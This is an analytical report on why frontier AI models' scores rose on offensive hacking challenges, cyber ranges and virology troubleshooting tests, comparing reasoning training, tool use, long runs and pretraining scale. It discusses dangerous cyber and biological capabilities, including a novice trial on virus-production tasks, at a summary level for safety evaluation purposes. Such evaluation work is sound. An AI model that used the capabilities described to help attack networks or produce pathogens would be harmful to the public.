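o1's advantage depends on which model it is compared with. It solved 18 challenges, while GPT-4o, from the same company, solved 11. That is a real improvement and less likely to come from differences in testing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, since the pretraining and other post-training may also have differed. o1 solved only four more challenges than the newer Claude. It solved everything that Claude solved, but if the two models were equally good, four extra successes and no losses would occur by chance about one time in eight. o1-preview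 did no better than Claude.

OpenAI's o1 solved three challenges that no other model solved, and all three involved cryptography. This is consistent with reasoning training helping most on problems that resemble mathematics, although three challenges are limited evidence. DeepSeek's R1 also skews towards mathematics.

The institutes also looked at how many messages the models needed. o1 was no more efficient than the best of the other models on challenges that took few messages, but it kept solving more as the count rose, after the others had mostly levelled off. o1 therefore gained more from longer runs than o1-preview and the models without reasoning training did, as one would expect if reasoning training and extended inference work together.

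The British half of the evaluation was less favourable to o1. On challenges that a technically minded non-expert could solve, o1 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 79%, compared with 90% for the newer Claude. At apprentice level, o1 solved 36% and Claude 46%. (US AISI and UK AISI give o1's apprentice score as 46% in their summary but 36% in their results section. The 36% figure also appears in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the overview from NIST, the American standards agency that housed US AISI.) There were only 13 apprentice-level challenges, so a gap of 10 points is little more than one challenge, and the two models can fairly be considered about equal.

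These scores may understate o1's abilities. The version the institutes tested had problems with calling tools and formatting its output, and they had to adjust their scaffolds to help it recover. They expected that a version better suited to tool use might do better on many of the tests, and OpenAI's next models gave some indication of how much better.

### What changed with o3

OpenAI attributes the higher CTF scores of o3 and o4-mini to "improved tool use and ability to make use of long rollouts". The ability to use long rollouts is close to the extended-inference half of the common-cause claim. Improved tool use is ambiguous because the explanation doesn't include how OpenAI achieved it. It would be a result of reasoning training, broadly defined, if OpenAI rewarded the models for successful runs with tools, as the researchers did in the search-agent experiment, but not if it came from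 imitating examples or from a better scaffold.

OpenAI's first cyber range results strengthen the point about tool use. The range had two simulated networks. In the larger one, based on a small online retailer, the model started with access to one machine and had to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. The smaller network had two machines. OpenAI tested GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini under three conditions: with only the goal and the access they needed, with hints that gave a rough plan, and with partial code for the solution.

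No model completed either network in any of 12 attempts when given only the goal or when given hints. Given the partial code, o3 and o4-mini completed the retailer network with what OpenAI calls reasonably high accuracy, while the older models struggled and did not always read the code properly. On the smaller network, o1 and o3-mini could also succeed when given the code.

Comparing the three conditions helps separate planning from execution, because the code removes most of the need to plan. With the code, o3 and o4-mini did clearly better than the older models on the retailer network, so much of their advantage must come from execution. This is consistent with OpenAI's description of the two models as staying focused on the objective and running complex commands correctly. Planning was still a serious weakness, since the models did not get far into the retailer network without help, and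 hints considerably improved o3's and o4-mini's progress. On the smaller network, o4-mini reached every intermediate milestone unaided but failed to carry out the final exploit.

A small gain from o1 and a large one from o3 are compatible with reasoning training having mattered a lot, because a hacking task usually requires both a workable plan and competent execution. As a hypothetical example, suppose that GPT-4o finds a workable plan 30% of the time and executes it correctly 20% of the time, so it succeeds on 6% of tasks. If reasoning training doubles the chance of a workable plan, the success rate rises to only 12%. If better tool use then raises the chance of correct execution to 80%, the success rate rises to 48%. Someone looking at the dates would credit nearly all of the improvement to tool use, but without the earlier gain in planning, the final rate would be 24%.

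Larger pretraining is a less likely explanation for the 2025 jump, because o4-mini is a small model. On SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of thousands of short factual questions that roughly measures how much a model knows, o4-mini answered 20% correctly and o1 answered 47%. OpenAI says it expects smaller models to know less about the world. Yet o4-mini solved 55% of collegiate challenges, compared with 13% for o1. Similarly, in September 2024, o1-mini matched the near-final o1-preview at hacking despite scoring only 7% on SimpleQA to o1-preview's 42%. The 2025 jump therefore did not require a model that knows more facts. General knowledge is not the same as knowledge of code, however, and o4-mini may have had better pretraining data for programming.

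Size does seem to help within a generation. On OpenAI's own challenges, o3 beat o4-mini at every level, by between 9 and 18 points. But this advantage disappeared in an outside evaluation by Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks. It set 36 challenges covering evasion of security controls, simulated network attacks, and finding and exploiting flaws. As OpenAI reports the results, each model solved 23:

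| Difficulty | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Pattern Labs also found that o3 solved several challenges that o3-mini had failed and did better on those that both could solve. This supports the direction of OpenAI's results but can't confirm their size, because OpenAI's summary gives no scores for o3-mini. o3's average success rates were lower than the pass@12 figures might suggest, at 51% on evasion and 29% in each of the other two categories.

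Pattern Labs' main criticism of o3 was that it sometimes treated a minor setback as a serious failure and changed its whole approach. OpenAI had described almost the opposite problem in GPT-4o, which backtracked less readily and stuck with a failing strategy. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a version that OpenAI fine-tuned on CTF challenges, including high-school and collegiate ones, to see how dangerous a misuser could make it. This version scored 3 percentage points below o3. The result suggests that general training had already given o3 most of its hacking ability, but it doesn't show that hacking practice is useless, because gpt-oss-120b is a different and probably smaller model.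 By then OpenAI had stopped reporting high-school scores because the challenges were too easy.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

The next big jump happened between two reasoning models. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that CTF scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming agents, in November. Since both models had reasoning training, its presence alone can't explain the difference, but more of it, or training on different tasks, could.

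These two figures don't belong in the earlier table, because OpenAI probably made its test harder between April and August, or counted attempts more strictly. GPT-5 scored 27%, while o3 scored 59% on professional challenges in April, but outside tests make it hard to believe that GPT-5 is much worse at hacking. For *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in live hacking competitions. In one of the hardest of the year it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and just behind the team ranked third in the world. The challenges were new, so GPT-5 couldn't have learned the solutions in training, as it could have with OpenAI's published ones. In *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities*, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) also judged GPT-5 smarter than earlier models, though not yet dependable for offensive work.

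OpenAI's post gives no cause for the rise from 27% to 76%. But according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), a report that OpenAI shared with the press linked the recent gains particularly to models working for longer on their own, which makes brute-force attacks more practical. Such attacks try many possibilities until one works, so they depend more on persistence than on insight.

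OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) fits this explanation. It describes GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as OpenAI's first model trained to work across several context windows, using a process called compaction. When the window fills up, the model condenses what has happened so far and continues from there, which lets it work on one task over millions of tokens. GPT-4o, by contrast, could ruin an attempt by printing one large file. OpenAI's next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, improved compaction further, and OpenAI describes its cyber capabilities as significantly stronger again.

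Besides adding compaction, OpenAI trained the underlying reasoning model on agentic tasks in software engineering, mathematics, research and other fields, and trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on real programming work. The card also confirms that at least some of this training was reinforcement learning on whole runs. In one exercise, a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and OpenAI rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The exercise was meant to prevent data loss, not to teach hacking, but reinforcement learning on whole runs should help with long multi-step tasks.

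OpenAI could estimate how much the longer runs contributed by testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with compaction switched off, or by giving GPT-5 the same working time and a comparable way to condense its history. Even then, some of the benefit of the longer runs would come from training, because OpenAI trained the model to use them.

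## Laboratory troubleshooting tests, with and without images

If reasoning training caused the jumps in both hacking and biology, scores on laboratory questions should have risen in the same models. Most of the evidence comes from troubleshooting questions, which ask why an experiment failed and sometimes include a photograph.

One of the most widely used recall tests is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, 1,273 of them on biology. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) compares many of its questions to a science quiz and suggests that this is because WMDP was designed for research on making models forget dangerous facts. Troubleshooting questions are meant to test tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up at the bench and seldom write down. The distinction is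 blurry, though, because a model that has read a forum post about the same failed experiment can answer a troubleshooting question from memory.

### GPT-4o, o1 and o3 on the same questions

OpenAI ran GPT-4o and o1 through several biology tests in December 2024 and repeated some of them for o3 in April 2025. The virology test has 350 single-answer multiple-choice questions from SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics. Each ProtocolQA question presents published laboratory instructions with a serious error added, describes the result and asks for a fix. OpenAI removed the answer options from the 108 ProtocolQA questions, so the model has to write its own answer. BioLP-Bench has a similar format. OpenAI wrote the tacit-knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and has never published it.

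| Test | Expert baselines | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology with images, pick one answer | 40% (average) | about 41% | 59% | above 40% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | 8 points below o1 | below 42% | below 42% without browsing |
| BioLP-Bench, written answers | 38.4% (average) | about 20% | 33–34% | not reported |
| Tacit knowledge, pick one answer | 57% (median), 80% (consensus) | above 57% | above GPT-4o, below 80% | 63–80% |

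OpenAI reports how far o1 led GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's scores here are calculated by subtraction. The lead was 18 points on virology, 8 on ProtocolQA and, including o1-preview, 13 to 16 on BioLP-Bench. The o1 models also led by at least 11 points on 50 open-ended questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had encountered in their careers. The first reasoning models therefore scored higher than GPT-4o on every troubleshooting test in the suite, but they outscored the experts only on tests where GPT-4o had already done so.

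Scores on laboratory troubleshooting tests changed surprisingly little with o3, even though scores on collegiate hacking challenges rose from 13% to 68% between o1 and o3. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI found that o3 remained below the median expert unless it had both a browser and no refusal training. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that o4-mini, o3's smaller sibling, scored 34% on BioLP-Bench, about the same as o1. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that even in December 2025, none of the models it compared, including the new GPT-5.2, reached the median expert on ProtocolQA.

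This makes sense if o3's hacking gains came from better tool use and longer runs, as OpenAI believes. Both help much less when a model only has to answer a single written question.

AISI's results look very different, since its best models score almost 90% higher than experts on written troubleshooting. The tests may reward different things. A ProtocolQA question has one planted error, and a model that suggests some other sensible fix will probably get no credit. Ho and Berg also doubt that artificial errors resemble real ones, and point out that anyone following a published protocol could look up the correct version.

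OpenAI has since built a test that avoids some of these problems. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves and that are not available online, then wrote three questions about each. Among 12 human experts with PhDs, the 80th percentile score was 36.4%. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the models, but only 3 points above GPT-5.1, and both are reasoning models.

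### Better recall or better reasoning?

On WMDP, o1 scored around 87% and human experts 60%, according to AI Frontiers. Ho and Berg describe the test as largely saturated, meaning that leading models have almost no room left to improve. Even a model that learned much more biology would barely raise its score, so flat scores wouldn't show that knowledge had stopped growing or that better troubleshooting must have come from reasoning. OpenAI ran WMDP on o1 but published no scores, so its results can't be used to tell whether o1 beat GPT-4o.

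Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, are still well below the maximum. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly, o1 47% and o3 49%. Factual recall therefore improved between GPT-4o and o1, and that improvement could account for some of the 8 to 18 points.

The small models offer better evidence for reasoning. o1-mini scored only 7% on SimpleQA, yet it beat GPT-4o on the tacit-knowledge test by a margin that OpenAI calls non-trivial. A model that recalls far fewer facts but gives better advice is probably making better use of the facts it has. It could also be that o1-mini had unusually good training data on biology, which SimpleQA wouldn't measure. Knowledge still matters, because o3-mini was the only model in OpenAI's April 2025 comparison that failed to beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%.

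### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has become the standard test of this kind. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how they made it. They recruited 68 virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (just under six years on average), who submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. The test covers methods that could be misused, but SecureBio left out the material it considered most hazardous.

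Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Human experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave them questions in the areas they knew best.

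| Model | Date | Reasoning training | VCT score | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | No | – | 67 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | – | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | No | 33.6% | 75 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | – | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Yes | 37.6% | 81 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 43.8% | 94 |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | Yes | 52.0% | 100 |

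The percentiles for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 come from AI Frontiers, and the last row comes from SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to beat every expert who had taken the test.

SecureBio states that AI's advantage over virologists did not come from reasoning models. The table supports this, because three models without reasoning training already outscored the median expert in 2024. Cai (2025), a SecureBio researcher, makes the same point about GPT-4o in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*.

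SecureBio's own explanation is closer to pretraining than to reasoning training. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts are poor at guessing that consensus. A model trained on papers, patents and forums from the whole field in effect draws on the knowledge of hundreds of specialists.

Reasoning training could still have helped models score further above the experts. In the comparison closest in time, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 75th percentile and o1, released two months later, scored at the 89th. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also had reasoning training and came out five months after Claude, scored only six percentile points higher than Claude. Reasoning training probably helped by a moderate amount that varied between developers.

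All-or-nothing scoring also makes the rise in scores look steeper. If every question has five statements and a test-taker judges each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability q⁵. On this assumption, the experts' 22.1% corresponds to judging 74% of statements correctly, o3's 43.8% to 85%, and GPT-5.5's 52.0% to 88%. The score almost doubles between the experts and o3, while accuracy on single statements rises by 11 points. The same compounding makes small gains in reliability look like jumps on multi-step hacking tasks, but here it comes from the scoring rule.

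### How much do images explain?

The models AISI tested first outscored experts on written troubleshooting questions in mid-2024, but did not do so on questions with photographs until mid-2025. This one-year delay is the main evidence that image input limited the models' performance. AISI based the image questions on problems a novice would face, such as identifying colonies in a dish or reading an instrument, so interpreting the picture is a large part of the task. Experts scored between 42% and 64% on the three sets of questions.

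However, better image input can't explain the gains on written tests. OpenAI's o1-preview could not take images, yet it scored 36% on BioLP-Bench, the highest of the models OpenAI compared in December 2024 and 16 points above GPT-4o.

The VCT results also suggest that poor image input was less of an obstacle than AISI's dates imply. A model that answered every text-only question correctly and failed every question with an image would score 31%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, so it must have got some image questions right, and many unless it was perfect on the text-only ones. Images may matter less in VCT because an expert's written description already contains much of what the image shows.

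Images don't seem to be what makes VCT hard for people, either. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a July 2026 revision of the test, in which 107 of the 279 questions are text only. Experts score 21.1% on the text-only questions, close to their 22.1% on the original test with images, although the questions are not all the same.

SecureBio's two sister tests allow a rough comparison with text-only questions, because they are modelled on VCT but contain no images:

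| Text-only test | Experts | Models in the 2025 study | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) | 64.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.5% | 49.2% | 56.2% |

The middle column comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models beat the experts and kept improving on text-only questions. Image input therefore probably explains why success on AISI's photograph questions came a year late. It may also explain part of o1's 18-point lead on OpenAI's virology test, its largest lead, but it doesn't explain the general rise.

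Even for the photograph questions, the effects of reasoning and image input are hard to separate. OpenAI trained o3 to crop and transform images as part of its chain of thought, so a model can now re-examine the relevant part of a photograph as it reasons. If this ability is why models outperformed AISI's experts in mid-2025, the result supports both explanations.

### Why the scores are a poor guide to causes

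A question's format can affect scores more than the choice of model does. On the original multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, AI Frontiers reports 78% for o3 and 79% for experts. When OpenAI removed the answer options, both scores fell by more than 35 points. OpenAI's virology baseline also fell, from an average of 40% in April 2025 to a median of 22.1% in December. The lower figure matches the experts' score under VCT's stricter marking, so a reader comparing the two reports might wrongly conclude that models had pulled much further ahead of experts.

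Refusals distort the scores too, and more so in newer models. GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessors on the tacit-knowledge test because it declined more questions. If OpenAI counts every refusal as a pass, its score rises to 83%, which would beat the expert consensus for the first time. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions about human pathogens. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered, but those questions may have been easier as well as less alarming.

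Some of the gains are also too small to rule out chance with so few questions. On ProtocolQA, 8 points is about nine questions out of 108. If two equally good models both scored near 35%, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five, treating their results as independent. The virology result is much stronger evidence, since an 18-point gap on 350 questions is nearly five times its standard error. Contamination is also a bigger worry for ProtocolQA, because the original questions are public. VCT uses original micrographs and photographs, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, and its makers share the questions mainly with safety teams, regulators and academics.

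The laboratory gains were far smaller than the hacking gains only from o3 onwards. Between GPT-4o and o1, scores rose by 12 or 13 points on the two harder levels of hacking challenge, similar to the 8 to 18 points in the laboratory tests. By o3, the gains over GPT-4o on those two levels had reached 58 and 68 points, while ProtocolQA had shown no comparable rise. (The hacking scores allow 12 attempts per task, so the points aren't strictly equivalent.) The similar gains up to o1 fit a common cause acting about equally on both kinds of task. The later jump in hacking scores looks more like the effect of a cause specific to agents that act through tools, which could still be reasoning training, but on actions instead of answers.

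### Do the gains reach the laboratory?

Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether models help people who know little biology. Zhang and colleagues studied tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices who could use only the internet scored 5.1% on VCT, little better than guessing at random on each statement, under the five-statement assumption. Novices with access to several leading models scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%. But only ten people did the written tests, and on many tasks the models did better alone than when novices used them.

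*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave half of them access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other half the internet without AI. Participants were told only the goals and had to choose their own materials.

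The main measure was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, though the cell-culture result comes close. The AI group finished the cell-culture task about six days sooner. Across the tasks, it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

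The trial provides stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a smaller but still useful one. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group was ahead at nearly every step but not at the end, which might happen if AI made each step slightly more likely to succeed but the last steps were still too hard for almost everyone.

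The participants' experience suggests why strong test scores translated so poorly into laboratory performance. Experts write troubleshooting questions in precise technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter or notice that an answer is wrong. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what to do with one's hands. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, and those who uploaded more did no better at cell culture.

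AISI is more optimistic about how much models help novices. In its studies, novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol compared with novices who had only the internet. It also reports that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link for cell culture, and any link may exist because more capable or more motivated people use the model more. The protocol result had a comparison group, but it concerns writing, which is closer than laboratory work to what the question tests already measure.

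Neither February trial can show whether reasoning training made the difference, because participants could switch freely between reasoning models such as o3 and models without that training. A trial that randomly assigned novices to one type of model could test this, but with completion rates near 5%, it would need far more than 153 people, or easier tasks.

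## Larger pretraining without reasoning training

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes pretraining and chain-of-thought reasoning as two separate ways to improve a model, and for GPT-4.5 OpenAI scaled up only pretraining. OpenAI then post-trained the model much as it had GPT-4o, mainly by training it to imitate good examples and by reinforcement learning from human ratings. Days earlier, OpenAI had published results for deep research, its o3-based assistant, on the same kind of hacking challenges and with the same rule for counting attempts. Comparing the two sets of results is the closest thing to a public experiment on whether larger pretraining alone could have caused the jumps.

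GPT-4.5 was certainly big. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for its input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output tokens. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, treats these higher prices as a probable sign of its size.

The extra pretraining also seems to have worked. On PersonQA, a test of public facts about people, GPT-4.5 answered 78% of questions correctly, compared with 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how much benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicted, so if it was weak at hacking, a failed training run is probably not the reason.

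### What scale did for hacking

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school CTF | 19% | 46% | 53% | 82% |
| Collegiate CTF | 0% | 13% | 16% | 55% |
| Professional CTF | 1% | 13% | 2% | 47% |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | low to mid 30s | – | 38% | 68% |
| Virology with images, pick one answer | about 41% | 59% | 56% | about the same |
| Tacit knowledge, pick one answer | above 57% | below 80% | 72% | 72% |
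| BioLP-Bench, written answers | about 20% | 33–34% | 29% | above 29% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | about 16% | 24% | 18% | 28% |

(Deep research had no browser for the CTF challenges. Some of the other figures come from the leads OpenAI reports, by addition or subtraction.)

Larger pretraining helped a lot with easy hacking challenges and hardly at all with difficult ones. GPT-4.5 closed about 54% of the gap between GPT-4o and deep research at high-school level, 29% at collegiate level and 2% at professional level. These shares probably overstate pretraining's effect, because GPT-4o's scores come from an older version of the test, with fewer attempts and less tool use.

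SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in existing software, and OpenAI scores it on a single attempt. GPT-4.5 scored only 2 to 7 points higher than GPT-4o and 30 points lower than deep research. It was also 38 points behind deep research on long tasks in a computer terminal, and 35 points behind on reproducing code changes made by OpenAI staff. Yet GPT-4.5 and deep research tied at 79% on short coding problems from OpenAI's job interviews. GPT-4.5 could evidently write good code but lacked the ability to work through a long task, which hard exploitation also requires.

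The results on MLE-bench, where an agent has at least 24 hours to compete in machine-learning contests, don't fit this pattern. GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini and deep research each won a medal in 11% of contests. OpenAI ran every model except deep research inside AIDE, an agent scaffold, which might have hidden differences in planning by supplying the plan. But deep research used a different scaffold and did no better, so the tie remains hard to explain.

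The comparison with o1 complicates the case that reasoning training caused the jumps. GPT-4.5 was about as good as o1 on high-school and collegiate hacking challenges, and slightly better on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. It was clearly behind o1 only on professional challenges. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute therefore improved performance roughly as much as the first version of reasoning training did on all but the hardest hacking tasks. Deep research was far ahead of both, as one would expect if the big hacking gains came from training on actions and long runs rather than from long chains of thought alone.

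### What scale did for biology

Larger pretraining matched or nearly matched reasoning training on two of the laboratory tests. GPT-4.5 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o on the virology questions, compared with o1's 18-point gain, and it tied with deep research on tacit knowledge. This fits SecureBio's view that models beat virologists because they were trained on what hundreds of specialists wrote.

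GPT-4.5 did less well when it had to write its own answers. It closed about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on BioLP-Bench, but only about a quarter on ProtocolQA. This may be because broad knowledge is enough to recognise the right answer in a list, while finding a fault in a procedure without a list takes some reasoning. However, ProtocolQA has only 108 questions, so the gaps could be due to chance. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as the one between GPT-4.5 and deep research would appear about one time in 13, and one as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and o1 more than one time in four. Deep research may also have had access to its browser for this test.

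The evidence for a split between hacking and biology is stronger. On professional hacking challenges, GPT-4.5 scored 2% and deep research scored 47%, and counting attempts differently could not plausibly close that gap. On the biology tests, the largest gap OpenAI reports between GPT-4.5 and any reasoning model is 10 points. If the gains in both areas have a common cause, it must affect hacking much more than biology, and pretraining must be able to replace much of its effect in biology.

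### Other differences between the models

GPT-4.5 and deep research differ in their base models as well as in reasoning training, and OpenAI has not described the base model of deep research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, puts o3, a version of which powers deep research, among the models trained with less than about three times GPT-4's compute. If that is right, deep research scored higher despite a smaller pretraining run, so the gap in scores understates what its later training added. But its base model may have had newer or better data on programming, which would make the gap overstate it.

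Deep research also had a lot of practice with tools. OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 similar practice by imitation, without reasoning training, and that might have closed part of the gap. Some evidence suggests that post-training other than reasoning training mattered. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's model was smaller and had no reasoning training either, so its advantage must have come from something else, such as better data.

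GPT-4.5 may not be entirely free of reasoning training. OpenAI used what it calls new alignment techniques to train it partly on data derived from smaller models, which it does not name. If any of those were reasoning models, GPT-4.5 could have learned some of their behavior by imitation.

Refusals lowered GPT-4.5's scores on some tests but can't explain the main results. After safety training, GPT-4.5 scored 0% on OpenAI's open-ended questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. An earlier version without that training scored up to 59% on one group of these questions. But both versions scored 18% on ProtocolQA. OpenAI reports hacking scores only for the safety-trained version, so it may have refused some of those tasks. But GPT-4.5 also trailed by 30 points or more on ordinary software tasks, which it had no reason to refuse.

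The scaffolds probably put GPT-4.5 at some disadvantage. OpenAI ran the terminal tasks with software written for o1, and METR, which tested an early version of GPT-4.5, used a scaffold optimised for o1. METR estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes at 50% success and placed the model between GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI also tried custom scaffolds and prompts where it thought they were relevant, but it doesn't report how much they helped.

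A much better test would have been to give GPT-4.5 itself reasoning training and compare the two versions. OpenAI released no such model.

### Pretraining during the 2025 jumps

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, was better at hacking than GPT-4.5, though it probably used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor, but OpenAI has published neither figure. GPT-5 beat most human entrants in a hard hacking competition, while GPT-4.5 had failed almost every professional hacking challenge.

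Epoch AI attributes the decision to the higher returns on post-training. Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new methods, tripling the small amount of post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling the large amount of pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that the methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training to match a model that would once have needed $200 million and $2 million. This is fairly consistent with GPT-4.5 performing roughly as well as o1.

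On this account, OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model because applying the new methods to one of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too many experiments and too much specially made training data and time, when rivals were already ahead on coding.

Epoch AI gives several caveats. The factor of ten rests on limited data and depends on the benchmark. The comparison covers only the final training run, while OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A larger model might also have written training data for GPT-5, in which case GPT-5 could have benefited from larger pretraining that isn't counted in its own compute.

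Training compute is an imperfect measure of pretraining anyway, since better data and algorithms get more out of the same compute. A more direct measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perfect predictor would score 0. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure isolates the contribution of pretraining because it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

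In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. In the first, which runs from 2022 until early 2026, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year. At that rate, a drop as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years.

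OpenAI's hacking scores therefore rose fastest while its pretraining was improving slowly. That is hard to reconcile with pretraining as the main cause of the 2025 jumps, at least at OpenAI. Pretraining may still have been important, because nobody knows how much a given fall in loss improves hacking ability, and a small fall might matter a great deal on some tasks. The measure also covers only code, so it is a poor guide to biology.

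### Whether pretraining returned as a cause in 2026

In Cotra and Denain's second line, the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast as before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series, which runs through GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, as confirmation that pretraining never stopped yielding gains. But the loss can also fall without a larger training run, because developers learn to get more out of the same compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the speed-up in AI research and development.

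OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives pretraining a much bigger role than Bengio and colleagues do in the *International AI Safety Report*. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The two views may conflict less than they seem to, since reasoning training could have caused the jumps by making an ability learned in pretraining reliable.

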